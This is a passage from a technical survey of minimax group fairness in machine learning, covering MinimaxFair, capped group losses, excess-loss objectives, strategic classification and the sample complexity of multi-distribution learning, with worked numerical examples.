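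Becker and colleagues also drew single sets from the game's lottery and measured their ex post values. On several real networks with ten communities, these values were clearly higher than those of the other methods. But those other methods were weak, because the method of Tsang and colleagues and the step-by-step method for raising the lowest chance were too slow to run on the real networks. On the co-authorship networks with small communities, every method's ex post value was zero. On a YouTube network with 1,575 communities among 3,000 people, all the methods had similar ex post values, far below the game's ex ante value.

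The lottery helps most when one set can't serve every community. On artificial networks of 500 people, the ex ante and ex post values were almost identical when the communities were defined by gender. Communities defined by region, gender and ethnicity together are much smaller and harder for one set to serve.

Even the ex post values are averages over many cascades. *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* argues that these averages can hide very unequal outcomes. If a message always reaches everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and is equally likely to reach either group, then everyone has a 0.5 chance of receiving it. This can happen even with a fixed seed set, because the cascade itself is random.

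Becker and colleagues report no running times and did not optimise their code for speed.

Fairness can greatly reduce the total spread in theory. Suppose one person can inform 49 others with certainty, another 50 people have no links, and the campaign has one seed. Choosing the well-connected person informs 50 people. The fairest lottery gives that person and each of the 50 isolated people an equal chance of being the seed, which informs fewer than 2 people on average. In the experiments, the loss was small. The game's total spread was close to that of the standard algorithm on most networks and nearly identical on the YouTube network, but the gap was larger on the co-authorship networks.

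## Prediction models, with a training routine as the best response

A bank that predicts defaults already has a routine for training a model on past data. Diana and colleagues use that routine as the best response in MinimaxFair, their algorithm for prediction models. They assume that training always returns the model with the lowest weighted loss. This is true of linear regression, but most classifiers come from training routines with no proven limit on their error.

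### One trained model per round

The designer is now a learner who chooses among all models of one type, such as all linear regressions on a fixed list of features. In each round, the learner converts the group weights into weights on individual data points, as the investment firm did for investors, and trains a model on the weighted data. The adversary then updates the group weights as before. After T rounds, the solution is an equal mixture of all T models.

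Training a separate model for each group is simpler, but it only works if the groups don't overlap. The user also has to know each person's group to pick the right model, which can be illegal in lending and insurance. MinimaxFair requires group membership only during training.

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) had already applied the minimax objective to classification. Its algorithm also alternates between training and reweighting, but Diana and colleagues note that it has no convergence analysis. For MinimaxFair, they use the tightest of the earlier bounds, T = (ln g)/(2ε²), which holds if training is exact. For 4 groups and ε = 0.1, that means training 70 models.

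The step size printed in the paper is missing a square root. This is almost certainly a misprint, since *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, a later paper with the same first author, uses the same update with the square root.

If the groups don't overlap, starting each group at its population share, as MinimaxFair does, makes the first model the one with the lowest overall error. The run then shows how group errors change on the way from the most accurate model to the minimax solution. However, the guarantee for small groups takes more rounds. The later paper uses crime data on 1,994 US communities in four race groups, the smallest with 88 communities. For that group, the number of rounds rises from 70 to 157.

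### Exact and inexact training

Weighted linear regression is a convex problem when no weight is negative, so standard software solves it exactly. The adversary's weights are never negative, so the theorem applies in full.

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* points out that when the loss is convex in a model's parameters, the learner can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging its models' parameters. No group's loss is higher under this model than its expected loss under the mixture. Suppose every outcome is 0 in one group and 1 in another, and the mixture predicts 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each group's expected squared error is 0.26, but always predicting 0.5 lowers it to 0.25. The averaged model is also fair ex post, because no model is drawn at random.

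Classification is harder because the share of people a classifier gets wrong is not a convex function of its parameters, and no efficient method minimises it in general. Most learners instead minimise log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the adversary also updates on log-loss, MinimaxFair solves the minimax problem for log-loss. The bound on the number of rounds then requires a cap on log-loss, which otherwise has no upper limit.

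The group with the highest log-loss may not be the one with the highest error rate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 for everyone in group 1. It gets all of them wrong, with a log-loss of 0.80. In group 2, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for nine people in ten and 0.0001 for the tenth. It gets only 10 percent of them wrong, but the log-loss is 0.93, so the adversary moves weight to group 2.

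Diana and colleagues tested how much this matters using data on 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank, grouped by occupation. They plotted overall loss against worst-group loss for a range of models, once with log-loss and once with classification error. The two curves had similar shapes, so log-loss was a good substitute for classification error on this data.

If the adversary updates on classification error while the learner trains on log-loss, the bound on the adversary's regret still holds, but nothing limits how far each model is from a best response, so the convergence proof fails. Diana and colleagues call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in this setting. It is still possible to measure the mixture's error on each group in the data, but not to know how much lower the highest group error could have been.

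Small training errors with a known bound do little harm. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) considers large families of groups and compares the learner's loss in each group with that of the best model for that group. Its guarantee holds even if the oracle's answer falls short of the best weighted sum over the data points by up to 1. However, the oracle must choose a group and a model together, which is harder than ordinary training, and the number of oracle calls grows roughly as 1/ε⁴.

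A learner who wants a single classifier can take a majority vote of the models in the mixture. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues prove in *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* that with two classes, the vote's worst-group error is at most twice the mixture's, because the vote is wrong about a person only if at least half of the models are. The bound is useful when errors are rare, but if the mixture's worst-group error is 0.325, it guarantees only that the vote's is at most 0.65.

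### The crime data and a doubtful starting error

The clearest test of the theory is a linear regression that predicts violent crime in 1,594 US communities, which Diana and colleagues sort by their largest racial group. They report that the first model has a mean squared error of 0.3 for plurality-Black communities and 0.005 for plurality-white ones. After many rounds, the largest group error is slightly under 0.02. Three of the four groups have nearly equal errors, and the plurality-white communities have a slightly lower error.

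The starting error of 0.3 is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. The first model has the lowest overall error, so its overall error must also be below 0.02. A group with an error of 0.3 could then make up at most a fifteenth of the communities. The strategic classification paper uses a slightly larger version of the data, in which the race groups have 1,572, 219, 88 and 115 communities. If the plurality-Black group is the one with 219, it makes up 11 percent of the total, which is too large a share for an error of 0.3 to be possible. The correct figure may be 0.03, in which case the game reduced the worst-group error by about a third instead of more than 90 percent.

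These are errors on the training data. Diana and colleagues also ran two tests in which they held out a quarter of the data. In the first, a regression predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, and the errors on the held-out data were nearly the same as in training. In the second, a classifier separated normal network connections from attacks, with network protocols as groups. The largest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on the held-out data, a difference that is tiny in absolute terms but about a third of the training error.

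Both data sets are large and raise no obvious fairness concerns. For the smaller data sets about people, Diana and colleagues report only training errors, so they don't show how well the method protects a small demographic group on new data. The next section covers the separate problem of how much data each group needs.

### Capping group losses instead of minimising the largest

Protecting the worst-off group can raise the overall error, and there may be several minimax solutions with different overall errors. Diana and colleagues therefore also solve a relaxed problem, minimising the overall error while keeping every group's loss at or below a cap γ, which can't be lower than V. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) had studied the same kind of constraint in *Fair Regression* under the name "bounded group loss".

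The adversary in this version holds a penalty λ(k) for each group, starting at 0. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains a model with weight p(k) + λ(k) on each group's loss, where p(k) is the group's share of the population.
2. The adversary adds η × (loss of group k − γ) to each penalty, and sets any negative penalty to 0.

A group's penalty therefore rises while its loss is above the cap and falls while it is below. The mixture of all the models has an overall error within ε of the best possible, and its group losses exceed the cap by at most about ε, after

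T = (1/(4ε²)) · (1/ε² + 2g)²

rounds. For 4 groups and ε = 0.1, this is 291,600 rounds, compared with 70 for MinimaxFair. Halving ε raises the two numbers to about 16.6 million and 278.

The relaxed bound is so much larger because the penalties must be allowed to grow to 1/ε. If a penalty could never exceed 1, the learner might accept a loss far above the cap in exchange for a lower overall error. A penalty of 1/ε prevents this, because exceeding the cap by more than ε then adds more than 1 to the learner's objective, while the overall error can fall by at most 1. The bound on the adversary's total online regret grows with the square of the maximum penalty, so the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁶.

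Part of the increase comes from the step size, which Diana and colleagues set to 1/√t in round t. The standard analysis of gradient steps allows a step size matched to the range of the penalties. With that step size, g/ε⁴ rounds are enough, which is 40,000 in the same example.

To see the whole trade-off, the learner first runs MinimaxFair, which gives the lowest possible cap and the worst-group loss of the most accurate model. The learner then solves the relaxed problem for several caps between these two values. A mixture of two of these solutions can achieve any combination of errors on the straight line between them.

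The relaxed problem also makes it possible to work with false positives. Minimising the largest false positive rate alone is pointless, because a model that always predicts "no" has a rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues studied the trade-off on COMPAS, a data set of arrests in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

| Largest group false positive rate | Overall error |
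| --- | --- |
| 0.37 | Lowest possible |
| 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.44 |

A cap lets the designer state the acceptable loss directly, whereas group weights chosen by hand are hard to interpret. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that, in linear regression with two groups, giving one group more weight reduces the gap between their errors only up to a point, after which the gap grows.

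### Minimax errors and equal errors

Many fairness methods require every group to have the same error rate. No group does worse under a minimax solution than under equal errors, and some may do better. Suppose some model or mixture gives every group an error of e. Its largest group error is then e, so the minimax value V is at most e. Under a minimax solution, every group's error is at most V, and therefore at most e.

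The argument applies only to exact equality. A rule that allows error rates to differ slightly might accept errors of 0.30 and 0.32 where the minimax solution gives both groups 0.31. The minimax solution is then worse for the first group, but it can never raise a group's error by more than the permitted difference. One can also value equality for its own sake, but choosing exact equality over the minimax solution means accepting a higher error for one group without helping any other.

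On the bicycle data, equalising the errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and did not lower them for the other seasons. This comparison was possible only because the training weights happened to stay non-negative on this data set. An equality constraint can require a group's error to go up, which makes some of the weights negative, and weighted linear regression is then no longer convex.

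The difference was larger on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex. Diana and colleagues used the same training heuristic for both standards. It fits two linear regressions, one to predict the loss from answering "no" for each person and one for "yes", and gives the answer with the lower predicted loss.

| Standard | Lowest group error | Highest group error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax | 0.295 | 0.325 |
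| Equal errors | about 0.38 | about 0.39 |

Equalising the errors made every group do worse, including those that started with the highest errors. Diana and colleagues explain that equalising the errors required a model that was worse for everyone. Some of the difference could also come from the training heuristic, which may be further from a best response in one game than in the other.

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, by Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, describes the minimax standard as one that makes a group worse off only if the worst-off group gains. The objective is intended to do this but doesn't guarantee it. If two solutions both have a largest group error of 0.3, they are equally good by the minimax standard, even if one has a needlessly high error for another group. In the relaxed problem, the solution with the lower overall error is better.

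### Groups with noisy labels

A group can have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict rather than because the model neglects it. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which this makes the minimax objective do more harm than good. Every outcome in group 1 is 0.1, while outcomes in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must predict the same value for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6.

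| Prediction | Squared error, group 1 | Squared error, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The minimax objective selects 0.6, which lowers group 2's error by 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21. A mixture doesn't help, because group 2 has the higher error under both predictions. In the repeated game, group 2's weight therefore rises in every round and approaches 1.

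Agarwal and Zhang propose instead using the excess loss, which is the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss it could have had. Under this objective, 0.3 is the better prediction because its largest excess is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the other prediction. The best mixture predicts 0.3 with probability 7/8 and has a largest expected excess of about 0.026.

The learner first trains one model for each group to find its lowest loss, and then plays the game as before but with excess losses. For 4 groups and ε = 0.1, this takes 74 training runs instead of 70. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) uses a different method that avoids the extra runs. In an experiment on photographs of celebrities, this method was nearly twice as fast as Agarwal and Zhang's. Its excess losses were slightly larger when the groups were equally noisy and similar when they were not.

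If no model can help the noisy group, exact training does no harm. Suppose the labels in group 2 are coin flips, so every classifier is wrong about half of its members. The learner then picks the best classifier for group 1, however small that group's weight is. Inexact training can do harm, however. Suppose group 1's error is 0.1 and the learner runs 139 rounds, the number for two groups and ε = 0.05. After 100 rounds, group 1's weight is about 0.0003. A training routine that misses the lowest weighted loss by 0.0003 could then return a classifier that is wrong about nearly everyone in group 1. A flexible model could also memorise the coin flips, which would lower group 2's error on the training data but not on new data.

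The excess loss has its own problem, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models. Written with a small gap of 0.01, their example has these losses:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The excess objective selects the second model over the third, a choice that lowers group 1's loss by only 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.50. Agarwal and Zhang say that the minimax objective's choice, the third model, is arguably the right one. Mixtures reduce the problem but don't remove it. The best mixture for excess loss gives the groups expected losses of about 0.28 and 0.68, while the minimax mixture gives both about 0.46.

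The better objective depends on why the groups' lowest losses differ. If one group's outcomes are inherently random, subtracting the lowest loss avoids raising the other groups' losses without helping that group. But if the learner has collected less informative data about that group, the excess loss hides a disadvantage that better data could reduce.

A group's lowest possible loss is hard to measure when the group is small. The crime data in the strategic classification paper have 119 features, so a linear regression can usually fit the smallest group's 88 communities perfectly. The lowest training loss for that group is then 0, and subtracting it leaves the group's loss unchanged, even if the group's outcomes are very noisy.

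### Software and perfectly fitted models

Amazon Science's *MinimaxFair* is a Python package for solving the minimax and relaxed problems. It supports squared error, log-loss, classification error, and false positive and false negative rates. Its code has not changed in about five years, according to a repository record, Ecosyste.ms' *MinimaxFair*. Fairlearn, a more widely used toolkit, has a BoundedGroupLoss constraint that limits the worst group's loss, as the relaxed problem does.

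These methods adjust weights according to training losses, so they can't work if the first model fits the training data perfectly. Every group then has a loss of 0, and the adversary has no basis for changing the weights, even if the groups' errors on new data will be very unequal. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *OxonFair*, using Fairlearn and a standard decision tree that predicts income. They required the model to recognise high earners at the same rate in each group. The gap in this rate between the groups was 0 on the training data but 8.8 percentage points on new data.

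Their own toolkit, OxonFair, starts from a trained model and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group on held-out data. This reduced the gap to 1.1 points. OxonFair can also enforce minimax fairness, and it produces a single classifier instead of a mixture. However, its search time grows exponentially with the number of groups. In another test, the search took 0.8 seconds for 4 groups and 43 seconds for 5.

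In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extend one of the related methods for equal treatment, which uses the same kind of game, to tasks with more than two classes and to several fairness constraints at once. They tested it on ten data sets and report fairness improvements of up to 92 percent. The constraints require equal prediction rates across groups, so the results don't show how well the method would minimise the largest group loss.

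### Helping the second-worst group too

The relaxed problem breaks ties between minimax solutions by overall error, which favours large groups. Suppose one solution gives three groups errors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the third group is larger than the second, the first solution has the lower overall error. Lexicographic fairness selects the second solution, because it minimises the largest group error, then the second largest among the remaining solutions, and so on.

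*Lexicographically Fair Learning* shows that small errors can disrupt this procedure. In its example, the learner can mix two classifiers, and α is a small positive number.

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First classifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0.5 + 2α | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 + α | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The exact solution is the first classifier, whose errors in descending order are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But if the learner overestimates the minimax value by α, the equal mixture becomes acceptable. Minimising the second-largest error then leads to that mixture, and the smallest error rises from 0 to 0.25. No approximate method could reliably match each of the exact solution's errors. The paper therefore accepts a solution if it is nearly optimal for some small relaxation of the limits at each stage.

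Limiting the second-largest error also creates a difficulty, because a mixture of two classifiers can exceed a limit that each one meets. For example, if one classifier has errors of 0.5 and 0 on two groups and another has errors of 0 and 0.5, the second-largest error is 0 for each classifier but 0.25 for an equal mixture of them. The algorithm avoids this by limiting the sum of the errors of every pair of groups, then of every three groups, and so on. Any mixture of solutions that satisfy these limits also satisfies them.

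With 20 groups, for example, there can be over a million such limits, and an adversary using multiplicative weights would have to track one weight for each. But the adversary can find the most violated limit by sorting the groups by error and adding up the largest errors. The players therefore swap roles. The adversary best-responds, and the learner becomes the no-regret player, who changes the model gradually. An adversary that jumped to the worst-off group could fail against a best-responding designer, but the learner's gradual changes prevent that here.

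For regression, the learner takes one gradient step per round instead of training a new model. If the losses, their gradients and the range of the parameters are all at most 1, and the accepted error is 0.1, the algorithm uses 230,400 rounds for the worst-off group and about 3.1 million for the second stage. The final model is a single average, so there is no need to pick a model at random.

Classification takes far more computation. Many times per round, the learner adds random noise to the past losses of each answer and calls the training routine on the result. With 1,000 people, a smallest group of 100 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the first stage alone has about 369 billion rounds. A polynomial number of calls to the training routine is enough, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

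### When people respond to the classifier

So far, we have assumed that people's features don't depend on the learner's model. In practice, applicants may open extra credit accounts to raise a credit score, or pay for a tutor to raise a test score. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* studies a learner who publishes a classifier, after which people can change their features in response. Being accepted is worth 1 to each person, so they make a change if it gets them accepted and costs less than 1. The costs differ between groups because some people have more money or time.

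A mixture causes trouble if people respond to it before the learner draws a classifier. Consider an unqualified applicant with a score of 0, who can raise it at a cost of 0.6 per point. Classifier A accepts scores of 1 or more, and classifier B accepts scores of 2 or more. The applicant would incur a cost of 0.6 to pass A, which would then wrongly accept them, but would not incur a cost of 1.2 to pass B.

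Suppose the learner will use A with probability p, and the applicant knows only p. Raising the score to 1 gets the applicant accepted with probability p, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6. The expected error is 0 when p is below 0.6 and jumps to about 0.6 when p is just above it. At p = 0.5 the expected error is 0, although the average of the errors under A and B is 0.5.

The convergence proof for the repeated game treats a group's average loss over the rounds as its loss under the mixture. This is correct only if group losses are linear in the mixture's probabilities. The paper restores linearity by having the learner first draw a classifier from the mixture and show it to everyone. People then respond to that one classifier, so the mixture's expected loss is the average of the individual classifiers' losses.

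Revealing the draw can raise the expected error, as in the example with p = 0.5, where it goes from 0 to 0.5. In other cases revealing it helps, and the paper cites earlier work in which both the learner and the people it classifies can benefit. Revealing the draw also means that everyone faces the same classifier instead of one drawn separately for each person, so the guarantee holds only ex ante.

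With an exact oracle for the strategic setting and enough data from every group, the algorithm finds a mixture within ε of the minimax value after 8(ln g)/ε² rounds. For 4 groups and ε = 0.1, that is 1,110 rounds, about 16 times as many as MinimaxFair needs. The increase comes from the proof, not from the strategic behaviour. The proof reserves half of the permitted error for sampling and uses a looser step from the equilibrium to the learner's guarantee. Each of these multiplies the number of rounds by 4. Minimising the overall error under a cap takes just over a billion rounds in the same example.

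When each group's loss has a simple form, the learner can use a single classifier instead of a lottery over several. The main condition, called separability, lets the learner describe any classifier by one threshold per group. An algorithm can then check every relevant combination of thresholds and return the best classifier. It needs no training oracle, but with 1,000 people and 4 groups it has to check about a trillion combinations.

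The experiments use a heuristic in place of the exact oracle. It trains a linear classifier as if nobody would respond by altering their features, then makes the classifier stricter to allow for people who do. The paper compares the game with two simpler methods on four data sets, with 30 percent of the data held out. Both methods run MinimaxFair. The first ignores people's responses, and the second then makes every classifier stricter by the same average amount.

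When every group could alter its features equally, ignoring the responses raised the worst-group error by about 20 percent on three data sets and 50 percent on the fourth. The average adjustment did about as well as the game on all but the crime data. When small groups could alter their features the most, it did much worse than the game. At the largest budgets, its worst-group error was about 2.2 times the game's on medical records of 299 heart patients, 1.4 times on German credit data and 1.2 times on COMPAS.

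## Learning from samples, where data and not rounds are the cost

So far, the designer could compute each group's loss exactly by averaging over the people in the data. A hospital that wants a diagnostic model to work for every group of future patients can only estimate each group's loss from labelled examples. If each label requires a biopsy, data cost far more than computing time. The learner then has to decide how many examples to collect, and from which groups. Researchers call this problem multi-distribution learning because each group's examples come from their own distribution.

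### The target and the VC dimension

The learner can request an example from any of the g groups at any time, and receives a random member of that group with its correct label. It chooses from a class of yes-or-no classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed list of features. The benchmark is the lowest worst-group error that any single classifier in the class achieves. With high probability, the learner's largest expected group error must be at most ε above this benchmark. The minimax value V is never higher than the benchmark, so a mixture of classifiers whose largest expected group error is within ε of V meets the target.

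The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every way of labelling them yes or no. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the class of rules that accept everyone above some score has d = 1. It can accept or reject any one person, but given two people with different scores, it can't accept the lower scorer and reject the higher. Linear classifiers with 99 features and an intercept have d = 100.

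Learning for a single group takes on the order of d/ε² examples. Estimating one classifier's error to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, and the factor of d arises because the estimates must be accurate for every classifier in the class at once. For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 40,000 examples. Collecting that many from each of g = 50 groups takes dg/ε², or 2 million. These figures and the round figures below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

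Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, point out that a learner that collects all its data in advance needs dg/ε² samples in general. They ask whether about (d + g)/ε² samples, which is 60,000 in the example, would be enough for a learner that decides where to sample as it goes.

### Why fresh data in every round is wasteful

To play the repeated game, the learner can sample from the adversary's current mixture by picking a group with probability equal to its weight and then drawing a member of that group. Training to within ε on this mixture takes about d/ε² examples, and the game lasts about 1/ε² rounds. A fresh sample in every round therefore takes

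(1/ε²) × (d/ε²) = d/ε⁴

examples. In the example, 400 rounds of 40,000 examples come to 16 million, eight times as many as sampling every group separately.

Most of this is waste, because the weights hardly change from one round to the next. But reusing old examples can bias the results, because the adversary's later weights depend on classifiers trained on those examples. The usual guarantee for independent data then no longer applies.

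### One example per round

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022), avoid large samples by having both players use multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a weight on every classifier, and each round has two steps:

1. The learner draws one example from the adversary's mixture and reduces the weight of every classifier that gets it wrong.
2. The adversary checks one example from each group and raises the weights of the groups whose examples the learner's current mixture tends to get wrong.

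The learner needs only one example per round because that example shows whether each classifier in the class is right or wrong. The learner sets its weights before drawing the example, so lucky and unlucky draws cancel out over many rounds. A best-responding learner loses this advantage because it picks its classifier after seeing the data, so it favours classifiers that happen to fit the sample.

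The adversary needs g examples, one per group, but they don't depend on the current weights, so it uses the same ones for g rounds. The algorithm therefore draws about two examples per round on average. A February 2023 revision of the paper corrects a minor mistake in Lemma 3.1, which covers this reuse in the conference version. Awasthi and colleagues describe a variant in which the adversary draws only one example per round, from a single group.

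For a class of N classifiers, the total is on the order of (ln N + g ln g)/ε² examples, and Haghtalab and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. The algorithm stores a weight for every classifier, so it can't run directly on an infinite class such as all linear classifiers. The learner first has to build a finite list of representative classifiers, which takes about d/ε examples from every group. In the example, this adds 100,000 examples, for a total of 160,000.

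The conference paper's theorem bounds the expected value of the largest group error, but the proof supports only a bound on the largest expected group error. For the earlier mixture of options A and B, the expected largest error was 0.667 and the largest expected error was 0.467, while B alone had a largest group error of 0.6.

### Reusing a growing pool of examples

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, answered the open question with an algorithm that needs only a training routine. The learner best-responds again, but it trains on a pool of examples that it keeps throughout the game. Let M be a number of order (d + g)/ε². Each round works as follows:

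1. If any group's weight has reached twice its previously recorded peak, the learner adds examples until the pool contains about M times the peak weight of each group.
2. The learner trains a classifier on the whole pool, multiplying each group's average error by its current weight.
3. The learner draws a few fresh examples from every group, more for groups with higher peak weights, and uses them to estimate the classifier's group errors. The adversary then updates the weights.

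Reusing the pool is safe, even though the weights depend on it, because it is large enough to give accurate estimates for all classifiers under all weightings at once. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of classifier-weighting pairs. The number of classifiers that differ on a sample grows roughly exponentially with d, and the number of weightings on a fine grid grows exponentially with g, so M depends on d + g rather than d × g.

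The pool's final size is M times the sum of the groups' peak weights. The sum starts at 1 and would approach g if every group held nearly all the weight at some point. The hardest part of the proof shows that the sum stays below a power of a logarithm.

Any group whose weight reaches 1/4 must have climbed from 1/8 or less, and at most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. If each climb takes about 1/ε² rounds, only a few groups can reach 1/4, because the whole game is only a logarithmic factor longer than one climb.

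A group's weight climbs slowly because the learner best-responds. Each best response has a weighted loss of at most V under the current weights. Its loss under the weights from the start of the climb is at least that of the best response at that time, which is usually close to V. A group could double its weight in only 1/ε rounds if these two losses were far apart, but the adversary's low online regret limits how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to groups with smaller peaks by treating groups that rise together as one.

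| Method | Order of examples | d = 100, g = 50, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group only | d/ε² | 40,000 |
| Every group separately | dg/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Fresh training data every round | d/ε⁴ + g/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, with a list of representatives | (d + g)/ε² + dg/ε | 160,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + g)/ε² | 60,000 |

The d/ε² term covers training, and a learner with only one group would need it too. The g/ε² term covers measuring the groups, because estimating even one classifier's error on a group to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples from that group. For convex losses, *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) shows that g in this term can be replaced with the number of groups that are clearly worse off than the rest.

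These figures show how the amount of data needed grows, but they aren't suitable for deciding how much data a hospital should collect. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, the first round's training pool alone would contain about 35 trillion examples.

#### Fewer rounds instead of reused data

Peng (2023) independently reached almost the same bound in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. Peng's learner draws fresh data but uses fewer rounds. The number of rounds needed is proportional to the square of the range of the losses, so if all group losses in a round are within about √ε of the benchmark, the game needs only 1/ε rounds instead of 1/ε².

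To get such losses, Peng runs the wasteful algorithm inside each round with a larger permitted error of √ε. This takes (d + g)/(√ε)⁴ = (d + g)/ε² examples, no more than the round already needs. The resulting classifier's error on every group is at most √ε above the benchmark. A test then removes classifiers for which rounding up errors far below the benchmark would distort the average, and the algorithm rounds up those errors for the rest.

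The total is now (d + g)/ε³ samples, and the improved algorithm can replace the wasteful one inside each round. Repeating this replacement lowers the exponent of 1/ε from 4 to 3, 8/3, 5/2 and so on towards 2. (The paper lists the third value as 8, but multiplying its numbers of rounds and samples gives 8/3.) In the example, the number of samples falls from 24 million to 1.2 million, then 442,000, then 268,000. The method takes exponential time even with a fast training routine, so Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is more practical.

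### How often the learner has to collect data

A learner that samples adaptively has to wait for each batch of results before requesting the next, which is slow if each batch requires another round of biopsies. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm may request new examples in each of its roughly 1/ε² rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how few batches are enough.

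Suppose first that some classifier in the class makes no errors on any group. With r batches, the learner needs about (d · g^(2/r) + g)/ε examples, and no method can reduce the factor g^(2/r) below about g^(1/r). The proof of this lower bound uses groups that need very different numbers of examples. With 100 groups, one might need d examples, ten might need d/10 each, and the other 89 might need d/100 each, but the learner doesn't know which groups need more.

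With three batches, the learner can solve this using 3.1d examples. It draws d/100 from every group, then d/10 from each of the 11 groups it hasn't yet learned, and finally d from the last one. With two batches, it has to skip a step, so it draws either d examples from each of the 11 remaining groups in the second batch or d/10 from each of the 100 groups in the first. Either choice takes at least 11d in total.

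When every classifier makes some errors, about √g batches are enough, however small ε is, to keep the total number of samples near (d + g)/ε². For 50 groups, that is about 7 batches instead of 400. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao also prove that methods of this general type can't use many fewer batches.

### Paying only for labels

Unlabelled examples are often easier to get than labels. A hospital may have thousands of scans but need a specialist to label each one. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, count only labels towards the amount of data used. Their learner repeatedly discards classifiers that are clearly too inaccurate and requests labels mainly for examples on which the remaining classifiers disagree.

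The savings depend on the disagreement coefficient, θ. If several classifiers each differ from the best one on at most a share r of every group, then together they disagree with one another on at most θr. Let ν be the benchmark error. If ν is at most a hundredth of ε, the learner needs about θ(d + g) ln(1/ε) labels. For larger ν it needs about

θ(d + g)(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + gν/ε².

The last term arises only when there are several groups. A learner with one group can ignore people on whom all the good classifiers agree, because their labels don't affect which classifier is best. When there are more groups, those labels help determine which group is worst off. Zhang and Zhou prove that the term is unavoidable if the learner has to output a classifier from the class.

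In the running example with ν = 0.1 and θ = 2, the formula gives about 4,100 labels. Zhang and Zhou also improve the bound for a learner who labels every example to (d + g)(ν + ε)/ε², which is 9,000 here. The earlier estimate of 60,000 doesn't account for the low error rate.

### A separate benchmark for each group

Multi-group learning is more demanding because the predictor's error on each group must be close to the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves on that group. The best classifier can differ from group to group, and *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no classifier in the class meets this target.

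A third of the population belongs only to group 1, a third to both groups, and a third only to group 2. The correct answer is "yes" with probability 1/2, 2/3 and 0 in these three parts. The class contains only the classifiers "always yes" and "always no".

| Predictor | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always yes | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| Always no | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Coin toss between them, the minimax mixture | 0.500 | 0.500 |
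| Yes for everyone in group 1, no for everyone else | 0.417 | 0.167 |

The multi-group benchmarks are 0.417 and 0.333. No mixture of the two classifiers meets both, but the last predictor does, because it can treat people differently according to their groups. Any predictor that meets the multi-group target also meets the minimax target, since no group's own benchmark can exceed V. The drawback, as with a separate model for each group, is that the predictor has to know which groups each person belongs to.

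*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* achieves this target with about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_H is the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_G is that of the family of groups. Because the bound depends on d_G rather than the number of groups, it can be used even when the family is infinite. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for any method, so using a training oracle requires no extra data.

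The guarantee multiplies each group's excess error by the group's share of the population, so it is weak for small groups. Guaranteeing an excess of ε within a group that makes up 1 percent of the population takes 10,000 times as many examples. If each person belongs to only a few groups and the learner can list them, it takes only 100 times as many. The learner can then use an ordinary training routine instead of one that has to choose a group and a classifier together.

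### Replacing the mixture with a fixed predictor

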